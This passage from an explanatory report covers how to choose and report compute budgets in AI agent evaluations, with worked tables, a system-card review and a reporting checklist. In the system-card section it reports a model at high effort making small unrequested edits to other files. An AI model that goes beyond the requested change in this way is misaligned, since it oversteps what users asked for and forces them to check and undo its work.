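The cost per success is lowest at 40 turns. AISI suggests that finding this low point can maximize the estimate of capability without overspending, but in this example stopping there would miss a quarter of the successes, and the slope at 80 turns is still 33 points per tenfold increase in budget. The low point is useful to a company that has plenty of tasks to choose from and wants the most successes for its money. Somebody who values a success at $20 would pay for the extra turns, because each additional success costs $12. An attacker who expects to gain thousands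 of dollars would pay for many more. A safety assessment should therefore include the low point among its budgets, and its largest budget should be well above it.

The low point in cost per success is also easy to misplace. If five more runs had succeeded within 20 turns, cost per success at that budget would also have been $4. Easy tasks produce cheap successes early, which moves the low point toward small budgets, so evaluators should calculate it separately for hard tasks. If no run succeeds, cost per success is undefined, and the report should give the total amount spent and state that there were no successes.

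#### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a different stopping rule, the "minimum informative budget". It checks whether a model has stopped getting further when given more compute, to distinguish a model that can't do the tasks from one that ran out of budget.

In the example, suppose the agent solves 4 of the 20 tasks at least twice with 20 turns, 9 with 40 turns and the same 9 with 80. Its reach stops rising at 40 turns, but its success rate keeps climbing because it solves those 9 tasks more consistently. The evaluator has to test 80 turns to learn that 40 are enough to show which tasks the agent can do, but not how reliably it can do them.

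AISI has not yet published a precise definition, and reach is an imperfect stopping signal because it can stay level over one doubling and rise at the next if the remaining tasks are much longer than the others. The right budget also changes with the model. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. An evaluator who reuses last year's largest budget should recheck the slope and reach for each new model.

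### Predicting high-budget results from cheap runs

If evaluators could predict the top of the curve from short runs, they could avoid much of this expense. AISI lists this as an open problem and is developing methods. Extending the curve in a straight line would overshoot any plateau that the short runs didn't reach.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues propose in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that looking at individual tasks may give better forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies little between runs, so a model's chance of solving it climbs from near zero over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth because different tasks become solvable at different budgets.

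Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of AI models. The full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 26.8 billion tokens. Even if the shorter runs had to be repeated 20 times for every task, they would use at most 2.1 billion.

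Telling two models apart is easier than predicting what either will score at 50 million tokens, though. Jorgensen and colleagues also report that it is hard to predict which new tasks new models will solve. If a task needs about 20 million tokens, runs that stop at 1 million will all fail, just as they would on an impossible task. Those late successes may matter most for safety assessments, and short runs provide little information about them.

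Cheap runs are therefore good for comparing models early and for deciding where to spend money, but they can't yet replace expensive runs on the hardest tasks. An evaluator who wants to publish a forecast can first test the method on an older model by fitting it to results up to 10 million tokens, predicting the score at 50 million, and comparing that with the actual score. If the prediction is off by eight points, the forecast for a new model is unlikely to be more accurate.

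### What a 2026 system card reports

Most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed left out their limits, but reporting has since improved. In March 2026, AISI wrote that some organizations had begun to publish their limits but the practice was inconsistent. Anthropic's September card contains several kinds of curve but also many single scores.

The card plots score against cost per task at different effort settings for several tests, including CursorBench, Humanity's Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. For ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code, Anthropic graded the work at intermediate points and plotted the score against both tokens and time. On the time curve, a team of five agents reached a score of 0.6 twice as fast as a single agent, and the token curve shows how many more tokens the team used. For ExploitGym, a cybersecurity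 test, the card reports results for time limits of two and six hours.

The main summary table gives one score per test, normally at maximum effort and averaged over five trials. But on FrontierCode, a test of software changes, Fable 5.1's score peaks at medium effort. With more effort, the model solves more tasks correctly, but it also makes small unrequested edits to other files, which count as failures. Anthropic reports the medium-effort result and explains the decline at higher effort, which a table of only maximum-effort scores would not have shown.

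Effort curves don't show how scores would change under a different cap on turns or tokens, because the effort setting changes how much work the model does within a fixed cap. OSWorld allowed 500 steps and Humanity's Last Exam 1 million tokens at every effort level shown. The card's results on ExploitBench, where models write attacks on a browser component, come closer to showing the effect of a larger budget. The cap was 300 turns, and in half the runs the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without a full exploit. This raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 to 12.61 of 16 capability milestones, so the model had sometimes been stopping when more turns would have improved its score.

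### A results table and a reporting checklist

A short table can give readers most of what they need from a sweep. For the invented test above, it could look like this:

| Turn cap | Success rate (95% interval) | Tasks solved at least twice | Average turns used | Average cost | Runs stopped by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% (2–18%) | 4 of 20 | 18 | $0.60 | 80% |
| 40 | 30% (16–44%) | 9 of 20 | 31 | $1.20 | 45% |
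| 80 | 40% (20–60%) | 9 of 20 | 42 | $2.40 | 12% |

The last column shows that only 12% of runs were still going at turn 80, so raising the cap could add at most 12 percentage points to the success rate on these runs. This limit would not hold if the agent knew about the larger budget and worked differently, or if the harness made it continue after it had finished.

The text that goes with the table could be:

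> With up to 80 turns per task, the agent succeeded in 40% of 100 attempts on 20 tasks. It did not know the cap, received no feedback, and could submit one answer per attempt. The success rate was still rising at 80 turns, so a larger budget might give a higher score.

The checklist below is for evaluators who have kept the records described earlier. Small teams should meet at least the requirements in the first column, and safety assessments should meet those in both columns.

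| What to report | Small team | Additions for a safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | The budget users will have, and twice that | A range from cheap use to the most a well-funded user might spend, overlapping with tests of earlier models |
| Results | Success rate for single attempts, with the number of tasks and runs and a margin of error | Reach, reliability and results for each task |
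| Limits | Every cap and timeout, and the share of runs that reached the main cap | The share of runs ended by each limit, and a check with the tightest one relaxed |
| Cost | Average cost per task, with the date of the prices | Turns, tokens, time, and cost per success on the hardest tasks |
| Answers | How many the agent could submit, which one counted, and any feedback | Results with and without feedback, and with several attempts |
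| Setup | Model version, effort setting, harness and tools | Context compaction, what the agent knew about its budget, and which safeguards were on |
| Interpretation | Whether the score was still rising at the largest budget | The distance to any safety threshold, and forecasts kept separate from measurements |

A small team can cover both budgets in the first row with one set of runs at the larger cap, without telling the agent the cap, by scoring each run at the halfway point and at the end. If ordinary users' agents will know their limit, the team should also run a few tasks with the usual cap stated in the prompt, to check whether the halfway scores are a fair substitute for scores under a known limit.
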